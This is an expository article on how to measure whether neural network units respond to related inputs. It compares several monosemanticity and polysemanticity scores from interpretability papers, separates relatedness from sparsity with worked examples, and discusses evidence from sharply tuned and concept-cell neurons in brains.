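To measure relatedness, one chooses which inputs count as responses, chooses a way to score the similarity of two inputs, averages that score over pairs of inputs, and compares the average with what chance would produce. Let aₙ be the unit's activity for input n, with no negative values, and sₙₘ the similarity of inputs n and m. The activation-weighted mean pairwise similarity is

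R = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ,

where both sums run over all pairs of different inputs. A pair has a large weight only if both of its inputs excite the unit strongly.

Unit 1 in the photograph example has activities of 0.9 for a cat's face, 0.7 for a cat's legs and 0.8 for the front of a car. Suppose the two cat photographs have a similarity of 0.8 and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the car. Then R is (0.63 × 0.8 + 0.72 × 0.1 + 0.56 × 0.1) / 1.91, or 0.33. If the activities stayed the same but the car were replaced by a kitten with similarities of 0.9 to the face and 0.8 to the legs, R would be 0.84. Unit 2 responds to only one photograph, so it has no pairs and its R is undefined.

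To find the chance level of R, one can shuffle the unit's activities among the inputs many times and recompute R each time. The average of these values approaches the mean similarity of all pairs, because after shuffling every pair is equally likely to get every weight. If the ten pairs of photographs have a mean similarity of 0.29, unit 1's R of 0.33 is barely above chance. Shuffling doesn't change a unit's lifetime sparsity, so the comparison is fair for both sparse and dense units. However, the shuffled values vary more for a unit with only a few active inputs, so such a unit needs a higher R before one can rule out chance.

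An average can also hide how a unit's responses are grouped. Suppose a unit responds equally strongly to several groups of inputs, with a similarity of 1 within a group and 0 between groups. If the groups make up shares q₁, q₂ and so on of its responses, R is close to q₁² + q₂² + …. R is then about 0.5 for two equal groups, the same as for a single loose group in which every pair of inputs has a similarity of 0.5. If one group outnumbers the other by 50 to 1, R is about 0.96, and the unit looks almost perfectly monosemantic. Some measures therefore identify clusters as well as taking an average.

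### Similarity according to an outside model

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik et al., 2025) applies this method to images. Its MonoSemanticity score for a unit is a weighted average of the similarity between pairs of images. Each pair's weight is the product of the unit's activities for the two images, after the activities are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. To measure similarity, a separate image model, usually DINOv2, converts each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. The similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Latents that scored about 0.9 responded to, for example, close-ups of koalas.

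The formula in the paper divides the weighted sum by the number of pairs instead of by the total weight. As written, it would make the score depend on sparsity as well. A unit that is fully active for 1% of images and silent for the rest could score no more than about 0.0001, even if the images that activate it were identical. But the paper describes the score as a weighted average and reports values up to 1.00, so the reported scores were probably calculated by dividing by the total weight.

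To check the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people two sets of images, each strongly activating a different unit, and asked which set was more uniform. They asked 71 people a total of 1,000 questions and collected three answers to each. The majority agreed with the score on 79.0% of questions. Agreement was 55.7%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The score therefore separates very uniform units from very mixed ones well, but ranks units with similar scores poorly. People saw only strongly activating images, so the study does not test whether the score accounts for weaker responses sensibly.

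The rescaling is a problem for units that are rarely silent. If a neuron's activity varies symmetrically around a middle value, a typical image has a rescaled activity of about a half, and all pairs get similar weights. The score is then close to the mean similarity of the whole collection, regardless of what the images that activate the neuron most have in common. This may partly explain why no neuron in the original layers scored above 0.01.

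The score also depends on the choice of outside model. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) found that the mean similarity of image pairs was 0.07 in DINOv3, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.52 in CLIP (the last two learned from images paired with text). These are the chance levels for the MonoSemanticity score, and the scores followed the same order, with CLIP's always the highest. One could correct for this by computing (R − R₀)/(1 − R₀), where R is the score and R₀ is the chance level. A score of 0.6 would become 0.57 in DINOv3 but 0.17 in CLIP.

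### Similarity according to the network itself

Filus and Pokuciński instead proposed a score that needs neither labels nor an outside model. It borrows a theory of similarity from the psychologist Amos Tversky, who in 1977 described objects as sets of features. In his theory, two objects are more similar the more features they share and the fewer they have separately. In the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, an image's features are the autoencoder latents that it activates above their average level. For two images with sets of latents A and B,

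T = |A∩B| / (|A∩B| + α|A∖B| + β|B∖A|),

where the vertical bars give the size of a set. Filus and Pokuciński set α and β to 1, which makes T the number of shared latents divided by the number active for either image. A latent's score is the average of T over up to 1,000 random pairs of the images that activate it. The reasoning is that a latent for birds' wings will tend to be active alongside latents for beaks and feathers, whereas the images that activate a polysemantic latent will have little else in common.

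Across 54 combinations of model and autoencoder, the rank correlation between the Tversky score and the MonoSemanticity score ranged from 0.22 to 0.93. The correlation was strongest for DINOv3, where outside similarities are least inflated. Even so, one DINOv3 latent that responded to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food had a Tversky score of only 0.05 but a MonoSemanticity score of about 0.3.

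Filus and Pokuciński also tested whether the Tversky score predicts how well a concept can be deleted. They trained a simple classifier on the latents, deleted the latent that mattered most for a class, and measured how much accuracy the classifier lost on that class. The loss was larger for autoencoders with higher average Tversky scores, with correlations of 0.84 for DINOv3, 0.78 for CLIP and 0.72 for BLIP2. For the MonoSemanticity score, the correlations were 0.88, 0.72 and 0.82. Each correlation comes from 18 autoencoders that differ in how many latents may be active at once, so sparsity could account for part of the relationship.

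Sparsity also affects the Tversky score directly, because any two images that activate a latent share at least that latent. If each image activates at most ten latents, T cannot fall below 1/19, or about 0.05, whereas with 64 active latents the minimum is 1/127. In one of the two types of autoencoder, the sparsest versions had clearly higher scores, but some of that difference would arise from their higher minimum alone. The score also depends on what else the images contain. A latent that detects the colour red wherever it occurs would score low because its images share little else, and a latent that responds to both sails and seagulls might score high because both occur in pictures of the sea.

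For neurons in MLP layers, Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, uses the neuron's own input weights. If a neuron receives the values h₁ to h_d with weights w₁ to w_d, its "neuron embedding" of the input is the list

e = (h₁w₁, h₂w₂, …, h_dw_d).

A neuron embedding lists each input value multiplied by the neuron's weight for that input. The sum of this list, passed through the activation function, is the neuron's activity. The list therefore shows how much each input contributed, and any value with a weight of zero becomes zero. Suppose a neuron with weights (1, 1, 0) receives two inputs, (3, 0, 5) and (0, 3, 5). The inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.74 because both have a 5 in third place. Their neuron embeddings are (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0), which have a similarity of 0. This correctly reflects that the two inputs excited the neuron for different reasons.

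Foote ran 10,000 texts through the language model GPT-2 small and collected up to 100 strongly activating examples for each neuron. A clustering algorithm then merged clusters of examples as long as the average distance between them (one minus the cosine similarity) was below 0.5. A neuron's polysemanticity can then be measured by the number of clusters or the distances between them. Clustering neuron embeddings instead of the unweighted inputs lowered the median distance within clusters from 0.31 to 0.21 and raised the distance between clusters from 0.63 to 0.73. The clusters were therefore more distinct, but Foote's evidence that they match human judgements consists of case studies. If an earlier layer had already merged cats and cars into one signal, their neuron embeddings would be nearly identical, and the method would count a neuron that responds to both as monosemantic.

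### Scores that use labelled concepts

If inputs are labelled by concept, one can measure how a unit responds to each concept without comparing inputs pair by pair. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (Yan, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) gives a strict definition, which divides all inputs into concepts that do not overlap and calls a neuron monosemantic if only inputs from one concept activate it. In practice, a sentence can be in the past tense, about football and in French all at once, so each division of the inputs covers only one kind of concept, such as tense or topic.

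A simple measure of sharing is salient-unit overlap. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare autoencoders with the layers they were trained on. For each concept, the paper lists the 80 units with the highest mean activity. The overlap is the number of units on every list divided by the number on at least one. In a layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, it was about 38% for four parts of speech and almost 9% for 14 categories of encyclopedia article. These two figures are not comparable, because adding a concept can only remove units from the first count and add units to the second. The overlap also depends on the size of the layer. Two random lists of 80 will share about three units in a layer of 2,000 and usually none in a layer of 16,000. A unit with high baseline activity, like the constantly active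 neurons in pseudosparse codes, will be on every list even if it distinguishes none of the concepts.

Fereidouni and colleagues consider overlap too coarse, because a unit may respond to several concepts at clearly different levels. Their main score measures how far apart those levels are. For k concepts, let fᵢ be the distribution of the unit's activity for concept i, let M be the average of these distributions, and let H be entropy in bits, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The score is

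D = √[(H(M) − mean of H(fᵢ)) / log₂k].

The quantity in round brackets before the division is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. D is 0 if the unit's activity has the same distribution for every concept and 1 if no two distributions overlap.

To test whether separability is useful, Fereidouni and colleagues tried to remove concepts from the models. Two methods that suppress only part of a unit's activity worked better on autoencoder latents, which have higher scores, than on the original units, one in all 40 comparisons and the other in 38. A method that silences units completely worked better on latents in only 19 of 40. These results support D as a guide to how selectively one can intervene, but D does not measure relatedness. A unit that responds to sport at level 1, business at level 2, science at level 3 and world news at level 4 gets a perfect score, although it responds to all four topics.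 A unit that responds strongly to two of the topics and weakly to the others scores 0.71. One that responds strongly to a single topic and weakly to the other three scores 0.64, so the most selective of the three units gets the lowest score. Fereidouni and colleagues assign a score of 1 to units whose activations all belong to one concept, but this rule does not apply to a neuron that is never completely silent.

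Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, start from a concept and look for the latents that carry it. They take texts labelled for the presence or absence of the concept and train a decision tree, a classifier that applies yes-or-no tests to one latent at a time. Their Feature Monosemanticity Score combines three quantities:

- *Capacity* is the accuracy of the best single latent, acc₀.
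- *Local disentanglement* is 2(acc₀ − acc₁), where acc₁ is the best accuracy of a single latent after the first one has gone.
- *Global disentanglement* is 1 minus the average gain in accuracy as the tree uses more latents.

The score is capacity times the mean of the other two. Härle and colleagues tested it on toxic language, Shakespearean style and 24 types of personal information. An ordinary autoencoder scored 0.27 on average, and one they trained with labels to reserve a latent for each concept scored 0.52. The ordinary autoencoder needed 41 latents on average to match the other's accuracy.

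The score is 0.25 at chance. If no latent carries the concept, every accuracy stays at 0.5, so capacity is 0.5, local disentanglement is 0 and global disentanglement is 1. The ordinary autoencoder scored only slightly higher, at 0.27, even though its best latents were right 70% of the time. Duplicates also lower the score. Two identical latents that both detect a concept perfectly give 0.5, because either can replace the other. More importantly for polysemanticity, the score measures only how many latents represent one concept. A latent that responds to both toxic language and chess openings could get a perfect score if none of the labelled texts mentioned chess.

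Some scores with "monosemanticity" in their name do not measure relatedness. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) uses the same abbreviation, MS, as Pach and colleagues, but its score is the squared distance of a neuron's activation from its mean, divided by the variance. For an on-off unit active on a fraction p of inputs, this equals (1 − p)/p whenever the unit is active. A unit active on 1% of inputs therefore scores 99 on each of them, whether they are all cats or have nothing in common. Yan and colleagues use the decorrelation of activations between inputs as a proxy for monosemanticity, but decorrelation can also increase without any unit's responses becoming more closely related.

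### Clusters and descriptions

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, look for neurons with several separate groups of responses. For each neuron in two stages of ResNet-50, an image classifier, they find the 50 image patches that activate it most, embed them with CLIP and divide them into two to five clusters. They then compute three scores: how well separated the clusters are, how closely they match the image labels, and how clearly each cluster fits one description, measured as the difference in CLIP similarity between its best and second-best matching descriptions. They compare each score with a randomised version and convert it to a number between 0 and 1 that equals 0.5 at chance. The index is the product of the three numbers, and a high value means that the neuron is polysemantic.

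The evidence for the index is mixed. Gupta and Kumar tested ten high-scoring neurons by inserting patches from one of a neuron's clusters into images. A patch from the same cluster as the original raised the neuron's activity by 0.15 on average, and a patch from its other cluster lowered it. The drop fits poorly with the claim of polysemanticity, since a polysemantic neuron should respond to either kind of patch, although the surrounding image may have suited only one. They also measured how often a real neuron outscores a randomised one, but for the later stage they report 0.987 in a table and 0.599 in the text.

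The separation and naming scores are also open to doubt. The randomised version for the separation score rotates all the embeddings together, which leaves every distance unchanged. Real neurons should therefore score at chance, yet Gupta and Kumar report that the separation score distinguishes them perfectly from the randomised version. The naming score rates each cluster separately, so two clusters that CLIP clearly matched to the same description would count as distinct concepts. The rankings are unstable too. The ranking of neurons based on 40 patches correlates at only 0.42 with the ranking based on 50, and changing CLIP's text model gives a correlation of 0.21 for the naming score.

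Another approach is to have a language model describe a unit in words, then test how well the description predicts the unit's activity. Often the prediction is only whether the unit is active. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, explain why this can miss polysemanticity. Their example is a latent that responds to Socrates and to Los Angeles, on about 0.01% of tokens in total. A random sample of text will probably mention neither, in which case a description that covers only Socrates will appear perfect, because "not active" is always the right prediction.

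Zhang and Wang instead divide a latent's inputs into low, medium and high activity, draw one from each group, and have a language model rank the three by activity using only a description of the latent. For 80 artificial features, they compared the correct description with one in which high and medium activity were swapped. The correct description scored higher on the ranking test for all 80 features, compared with 67 on a test that involves predicting activity on a fixed scale and at most 22 on yes-or-no tests. But a description can do very well on the ranking test even if it lists unrelated things, such as "mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles", so someone still has to judge whether it names one thing or two.

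The chance levels and even the direction of these scores differ, which makes it risky to compare their values.

| Measure | What it compares | Score at chance | A high score suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoSemanticity score | Images, using an outside model | 0.07 to 0.52, depending on the model | Related responses |
| Tversky score | Sets of active latents | Above zero, and higher in sparse codes | Related responses |
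| Distance between neuron embeddings | What a neuron reads from each input | No fixed level | Unrelated responses |
| Salient-unit overlap | The most active units for each concept | Near 0 in wide layers | Concepts that share units |
| Jensen-Shannon score | Activity levels for each concept | 0 | Different levels for different concepts |
| Feature Monosemanticity Score | Accuracy of classifiers | 0.25 | A concept confined to one latent |
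| Polysemanticity Index | Clusters of top image patches | 0.125 | Several groups of responses |
| Ranking test | Predicted and actual order of activity | 0.17 | An accurate description |

### The trouble with top activations

Researchers often judge a unit from the few inputs that excite it most, which can hide unrelated responses. Foote describes a neuron in GPT-2 small that has a common behaviour and a rarer one, with almost 50 examples of the first for every example of the second. If both behaviours were equally strong, a researcher who read 20 examples would have about a 67% chance of seeing only the common one, and a researcher who read 100 would still have a 14% chance. If the rare behaviour were also weaker, it might never appear among the top examples. Foote cites a 2021 result by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the top examples suggested a simple explanation of a neuron, but examples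 that excited it less revealed other behaviours.

Top activations can also make a unit look more mixed than it usually is. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 for French text, which has a strength of 1 whenever it appears, and a weight of only 0.1 for many other features. If those features occasionally reach a strength of 15, they will produce the neuron's strongest responses, at 1.5, and its top examples will be a mix of these features with no French text. French could still account for nearly all of the neuron's activity. Feature visualisation has the same bias towards extremes, because it searches for an input that produces the strongest possible response.

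The measures differ in how much of a unit's response range they cover. The MonoSemanticity score includes every image but gives strong responses more weight. Foote takes the first 100 examples that activate a neuron above 75% of its maximum, which captures more variety than the 100 strongest would but still leaves out moderate responses. The Polysemanticity Index uses only the top 50 patches, and Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that it may miss polysemanticity at moderate activation levels. Zhang and Wang's ranking test samples the whole range, so it can reveal when a description written from a latent's strongest examples is wrong about the rest, though it does not correct the description.

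### How finely to divide concepts

A unit that responds to cars and buses has a feature count of one if "motor vehicle" is a feature and two if "car" and "bus" are. Feature count therefore depends heavily on grain, meaning how finely one divides concepts. Splitting "cat" into ten breeds could raise a cat neuron's count from one to ten without any change in the neuron.

Pairwise similarity is less sensitive to this choice because it does not need a list of concepts. But calling a unit polysemantic still requires a cut-off for how similar its responses must be, which raises the question of grain again. Foote's method stops merging clusters at a distance of 0.5. At this cut-off, one GPT-2 neuron had six clusters, two of which, both concerning numbers of events, were close enough that a looser cut-off might have merged them. The clustering also produces a complete tree of which groups merge at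 which distance, which is more informative than the number of clusters at any one cut-off.

The set of inputs also affects how similar two inputs must be to count as related. In a varied set of photographs, cars and buses are much more alike than the average pair, so a unit that responds to both will score well above chance. If the set contains only traffic, the average pair is also similar, and the same unit may score no higher than a random one.

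A low score may also be due to the breadth of the label. The label-trained autoencoder of Härle and colleagues scored 0.37 on toxic language and 0.62 on personal information. They suggest that toxicity is a broad concept, and that narrower labels such as "hate speech" and "profanity" might fit the latents better.

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* offers a way to choose the grain. It distinguishes five criteria in current use: a unit responds to a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects a concept, has a short description, plays a single causal role, or cannot be split into smaller parts. A unit can meet some of these and fail others. The paper argues that only two conditions define monosemanticity. The unit must correspond to a single causally relevant variable in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail.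 For example, if later layers treat cars and buses identically, splitting a vehicle unit would add little to an explanation of those layers. On this view, similarity scores do not determine whether a unit is monosemantic, because responding to a coherent set of inputs is not one of the two conditions. The proposal makes the choice of grain less arbitrary, but someone must still decide what the explanation is for.

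### Which similarities count

Any measure of relatedness also needs a standard of similarity, and no standard is neutral. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that calling two things similar conveys very little until one specifies in what respect. At an airport, for example, a pilot might group bags by weight and a passenger by owner. The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin noted in *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (1985) that plums and lawnmowers share any number of properties, such as weighing less than ten tonnes, being possible to drop and being unable to hear well. They concluded that similarity alone cannot explain why some collections form sensible concepts, because people rely on their theories of the world to decide which properties matter.

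The inputs that excite a unit always share at least the property of exciting it. If that property counted as relatedness, every unit would be monosemantic. The Tversky score's minimum of 1/19 is a mild case of this problem, because the latent being tested is one of the features the score uses to compare that latent's images. Leaving the latent out of the comparison would remove the effect.

The right standard of relatedness depends on the question. Suppose a neuron in a language model responds to words beginning with "st", such as "stone", "study" and "sting". These words are closely related in spelling but not in meaning, so an embedding model trained on meaning would make the neuron look polysemantic even though it follows one simple rule. An outside model or human labels are suitable for finding units that people can understand. The network's own representations are better for testing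 whether the network treats inputs alike, but they will make two things look similar if the network fails to distinguish them. If a unit's responses are related under one standard and unrelated under another, the disagreement is a clue to what the unit detects.

### Polysemy and homonymy

The term "polysemantic" resembles the linguistic term "polysemous", but their emphases are nearly opposite. *La representación de la variación contextual mediante definiciones terminológicas flexibles* (2016), a study of how to define technical terms, explains that linguists traditionally divide ambiguous words into two kinds. Polysemous words have related meanings, such as the mouth of a person and the mouth of a river, while homonyms have unrelated meanings, such as the bat that flies and the bat that hits a ball.

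By this usage, the cat and car neuron is homonymous, and the cutlery neuron is closer to polysemous. In interpretability, "polysemantic" mainly refers to the homonymous kind, because unrelated responses make a neuron harder to interpret. Someone who sees that the cutlery neuron is active knows roughly what is in the text, though not whether it is a fork or a spoon. If the cat and car neuron is active, they can't tell whether the input contains a cat or a car, which are quite different things.

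Linguists do not treat the boundary as sharp, because related meanings can overlap to different degrees. They also recognise vagueness, or contextual variation, in which a word has one meaning that shifts with its context. The InceptionV1 neurons that detect a dog's head facing either way are perhaps closest to this. Foote found that neurons with several related but distinct behaviours were quite common in GPT-2 small. For these neurons, a degree of relatedness is more informative than the label "monosemantic" or "polysemantic".

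## Can sparsity and relatedness vary independently?

Reordering the activities in one unit's row of the response matrix can change relatedness without changing sparsity. S, kurtosis, the Gini index and a count above a threshold depend only on the values in the row, not their order, whereas relatedness depends on which inputs have the high values. For example, a unit that responded to a cat and a dog may respond to a cat and a car after the reordering.

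The argument also works for a whole layer. Reordering every row in the same way moves entire columns together. Each pattern of activity across the units stays intact but belongs to a different input, so the layer keeps the same set of population sparsity values. A sparsity measure that uses only the activities therefore cannot show whether a unit is polysemantic.

This shows only that sparsity and relatedness can vary independently. A trained network does not distribute its responses at random, and learning might favour sparse units that respond to related things, but this has to be tested empirically.

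Some definitions of sparsity obscure how it differs from relatedness. *Diversity priors for learning early visual features* describes lifetime sparseness as responding to only a few "different (although similar)" stimuli. Under that description, a unit that responds to cats and cars would not be sparse, although its S would equal that of a unit that responds to cats and dogs.

### An example with eight photographs

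Suppose there are eight photographs, four of animals (cat, dog, horse, cow) and four of vehicles (car, bus, lorry, van). Two photographs of the same kind have a similarity of 0.8, and an animal and a vehicle have a similarity of 0.1. Each unit responds with strength 1 to some photographs and 0 to the rest.

If a unit responds to k of the eight, its activity fraction is k/8, so S = (1 − k/8)/(1 − 1/8) = (8 − k)/7. Since all its responses are equally strong, its relatedness R is the average similarity of the pairs it responds to. The unit that responds to cat, dog, car and bus has six such pairs, two of the same kind and four mixed, so its R is (2 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.1)/6 = 0.33. The unit that responds to all eight has 28 pairs, 12 of the same kind and 16 mixed, so its R is (12 × 0.8 + 16 × 0.1)/28 = 0.4.

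| The unit responds to | S | R |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 0.86 | 0.8 |
| Cat, car | 0.86 | 0.1 |
| All four animals | 0.57 | 0.8 |
| Cat, dog, car, bus | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| All eight photographs | 0 | 0.4 |

The two sparsest units have the highest and the lowest relatedness in the table. The unit for all four animals is less sparse than the unit for cat and car, but the things it responds to are much more closely related.

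S can also change while R stays the same. If we add 92 photographs of other things, none of which activates the unit for cat and dog, the unit's S rises from 0.86 to 0.99. Its R stays at 0.8, because R depends only on inputs that activate the unit.

### The four combinations in real networks

People usually imagine a "cat neuron" as a sparse unit with related responses. The autoencoder latents that respond to close-ups of koalas are probably of this kind, since koalas are rare in most collections of photographs.

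Sparse units with unrelated responses are easy to mistake for these. Zhang and Wang imagined one such unit, a latent for Socrates and Los Angeles, and the human brain recordings described below include some likely examples.

Complex cells in V1 are often active, but each responds to one sort of thing, an edge of a particular orientation anywhere within a small region of the visual field. *Dual-feature selectivity* notes that complex cells respond to a large fraction of natural stimuli, which is unsurprising given how common edges are. Some autoencoder latents also have a simple interpretation despite being active on a large share of inputs.

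Finally, a unit can be active often and respond to unrelated things. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examines latents that represent the first letter of a token. In an autoencoder with 640 latents active at a time, the main latent for a letter should have picked out only that letter, but it responded to 8.9 letters on average, about a third of the alphabet. A latent counted as responding to a letter if it was active on at least half the tokens that start with it.

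Population sparsity is also separate from relatedness. Zhang and Wang treat having few active latents per input as a separate requirement from monosemanticity. They point out that a set of latents could match a set of concepts one to one and still have thousands of latents active on a single input. Each latent would have a clear meaning, but an explanation with thousands of terms would be unusable.

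### Where sparsity limits relatedness

Sparsity and relatedness are not independent at the extremes. R is undefined for a unit that responds to only one input. If a unit responds equally to every input, its R must equal the average similarity of the whole set. The table gives the possible values of R between these extremes for the eight photographs. The last column gives the probability that R exceeds 0.6 for a unit with randomly assigned responses.

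| Photographs that activate the unit | S | Lowest R | Highest R | Probability that R exceeds 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Undefined | Undefined | – |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 43% |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 3% |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0% |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0% |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0% |
| 8 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0% |

The highest possible R drops once a unit responds to more than four photographs, because there are only four of each kind and any fifth must be of the other kind. Similarly, in real data, a unit that is active on 30% of a collection of text must either represent something equally common or respond to a mixture of things.

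The limit is less strict for graded responses. Suppose a unit responds with strength 1 to each animal and 0.2 to each vehicle. It responds to every stimulus, and its S is only 0.35, but its R is 0.56 because pairs of animals receive most of the weight.

These limits can produce a false correlation between sparsity and monosemanticity, even among units that respond at random. The average R for such units is 0.4 in every row of the table from two photographs upwards, so sparser units are no more monosemantic on average. But if a researcher called every unit with an R above 0.6 monosemantic, 43% of the units that responded to two photographs would qualify, compared with 3% of those that responded to four and none of those that responded to five or more.

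Raw values of R can also mislead in the other direction. One unit responds to cat and car, another to cat, dog, car and bus, and a third to all eight photographs. Each unit's responses are split evenly between animals and vehicles, but the R values are 0.1, 0.33 and 0.4. They differ because R does not compare an input with itself, which leaves the first unit with no pairs of the same kind, whereas the third has 12. A sparse unit therefore looks more polysemantic than a dense unit with the same even mixture of responses.

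A fair comparison uses units that respond to equal fractions of the inputs, or compares each unit with shuffled versions of its own row. In a study of more than 600 autoencoders, Zhang and Wang found that the latents responsible for the largest share of activity were slightly harder to describe accurately than the rest, scoring 61.8% on a ranking test compared with 64.1%. The high-activity latents may also be active more often, which could have explained the gap, but it remained when Zhang and Wang compared latents that are active equally often. The same matching would suit a comparison of relatedness.

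If two layers differ in size, matching their number of active units does not match how often an average unit is active. Fereidouni and colleagues compared autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents and described their sparsity as comparable because 116 and 93 latents were active at a time. But an average latent was active on about 0.7% of inputs in the smaller autoencoder and 0.14% in the larger one. In both autoencoders, concepts shared fewer of their most active units than in the original model, and some latents were still polysemantic. Any difference between the two autoencoders could come from their size or from this fivefold difference in lifetime activity.

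### Sharply tuned neurons in the visual cortex

In *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions*, Zhivago and Arun (2016) tested whether a neuron that is selective for one set of stimuli is also selective for others. They recorded from 99 neurons in two macaques' inferotemporal (IT) cortex, the object-recognition area where Lehky and colleagues had also recorded. The monkeys looked at eight silhouettes: a camel, a cat, a face, a lamp, a bird, a jeep, a tree and a jug. Zhivago and Arun paired the silhouettes and made nine intermediate shapes for each pair that gradually turned one silhouette into the other. They also varied the size, position and orientation of each silhouette, for a total of 116 stimuli.

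The results favoured the hypothesis that each neuron has a characteristic sharpness of tuning that applies to all shapes, over the alternative that its sharpness around a shape depends on how well that shape matches its preferred features. The S of a neuron's responses along one series of intermediate shapes correlated at 0.70 with its S along another. A neuron's highest S on any series correlated at 0.90 with its S on the silhouettes outside that series.

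The pattern also held for stimuli with little in common. Zhivago and Arun recorded the responses of 28 neurons to 80 silhouettes and 480 natural textures, and S for shapes correlated with S for textures at 0.68. Part of this correlation is due to differences in baseline activity, because a neuron that fires constantly has a low S for any set of stimuli. Subtracting the baseline reduced the correlation to 0.42 and the 0.90 correlation to 0.78, so much of the effect remained. An earlier study by Kayaert and colleagues had found no clear correlation for shapes that varied in curvature and proportions. Zhivago and Arun suspect that one of those variations was too small to reveal a correlation.

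A neuron's sparsity on one set of stimuli therefore helps to predict its sparsity on another. However, Zhivago and Arun stress that a neuron's characteristic sharpness does not constrain which features it prefers. Sparsity constrains the width of the peaks in a neuron's responses but not the distance between them, so a sharply tuned neuron might respond to a cat and a jeep but to hardly any of the shapes between each of them and its partner.

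Selectivity did have one modest link with relatedness. More selective neurons tended to keep the same shape preferences when the size changed (a correlation of 0.55), and to a lesser extent when the position (0.39) or orientation (0.33) changed. Because these changes leave the object itself the same, the sparser neurons in this narrow sense responded to more closely related things. However, broadly tuned neurons have a smaller range of responses, so noise can obscure their preferences more easily. After a correction for this, the correlations fell to between 0.23 and 0.31.

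### Sparse responses without narrow tuning

In the auditory cortex of rats, few neurons respond at once, even though many of those that respond are not very selective. Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008), in *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, recorded from 145 neurons in awake animals, using glass electrodes that attach to a cell and so can detect neurons that rarely fire. They played tones, sweeps, bursts of noise and natural sounds. In any 50-millisecond window, fewer than 5% of the neurons raised their firing rate by more than 20 spikes per second, which is one extra spike per window.

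Hromádka and colleagues found that frequency tuning was broad, and that a few neurons responded significantly to every octave they tested. Their own description of sparse codes, in which each active neuron is "highly selective with a narrow receptive field", would suggest that each neuron responds to a narrow band of frequencies. The activity was sparse instead because half of the neurons didn't respond detectably to any of the sounds in the analysis, many responses were brief, and only about a quarter of the significant increases exceeded the threshold.

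If similarity means closeness in pitch, these broadly tuned neurons respond to rather different inputs. They are not necessarily polysemantic, because "the start of any sound" could be a single feature. But the results show that a low number of active neurons does not imply narrow tuning. The tuning of the silent half remains uncertain, since those neurons might have responded strongly to sounds outside the test set.

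A network can respond sparsely without connections that group related inputs together. Pehlevan and Sompolinsky (2014), in *Selectivity and Sparseness in Randomly Connected Balanced Networks*, modelled a network in which excitatory and inhibitory neurons connect at random and receive random combinations of inputs from an earlier layer. The total input to each neuron varies little from one stimulus to the next. Strong connections amplify these small differences, while inhibition cancels the part of the input that all stimuli share. As a result, the neurons are highly selective and few respond at once, even though their connections are random. Sparsity in a recording is therefore poor evidence that a network has grouped its inputs by meaning.

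### Concept cells and their associations

The medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, is essential for remembering facts and events. When doctors implant electrodes there to locate the source of a patient's epileptic seizures, researchers can also record single neurons. Some of these neurons, known as concept cells, respond to a particular person, place or object in many forms. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, a review by Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), gives the example of responses to different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to her written and spoken name.

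Concept cells are very sparse, but many respond to more than one person or place. De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016), in *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web*, examined whether the people and places that activate the same cell are related. They showed 49 patients about 100 pictures of familiar people and places per session. Of 550 units that responded to at least one picture, 261 responded to more than one, with an average of three. A unit that responds equally to three pictures out of 100, and not to the others, has an S of 0.98.

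De Falco and colleagues measured relatedness in two ways. Twelve patients rated how strongly they associated pairs of pictures. For all 49 patients, the researchers used web searches to count the pages that mentioned both items in a pair, relative to the pages that mentioned each. For each unit, they then compared the average association between pictures that both excited it with the average for pairs in which only one did. One neuron in the hippocampus fired for three of the patient's relatives and two celebrities whom the patient connected with one of those relatives. Its average was 0.89 for the first kind of pair and 0.12 for the second, on a scale where zero is the mean for the session.

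Across the units, pictures that excited the same unit were significantly more closely associated than the comparison pairs. The result held for 129 single neurons and for 132 "multi-units", signals that may combine several neurons. Visual similarity and the fame of the people did not explain it. Broad categories did not explain it either, because it persisted within them. For example, two actors who excited the same neuron were more closely associated than other pairs of actors.

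De Falco and colleagues also applied the reassignment argument to their data. For each unit, they multiplied its responses to every pair of pictures by the pair's association score and summed the products, which gives the numerator of R. They then shuffled the unit's responses among the pictures 1,000 times and recomputed the sum. Shuffling doesn't change the denominator of R, so this effectively compares the unit's R with that of units with identical sparsity. Across the 399 units analyzed, the real sums were significantly higher than the shuffled ones, so the neurons' responses were more related than their sparsity alone would produce.

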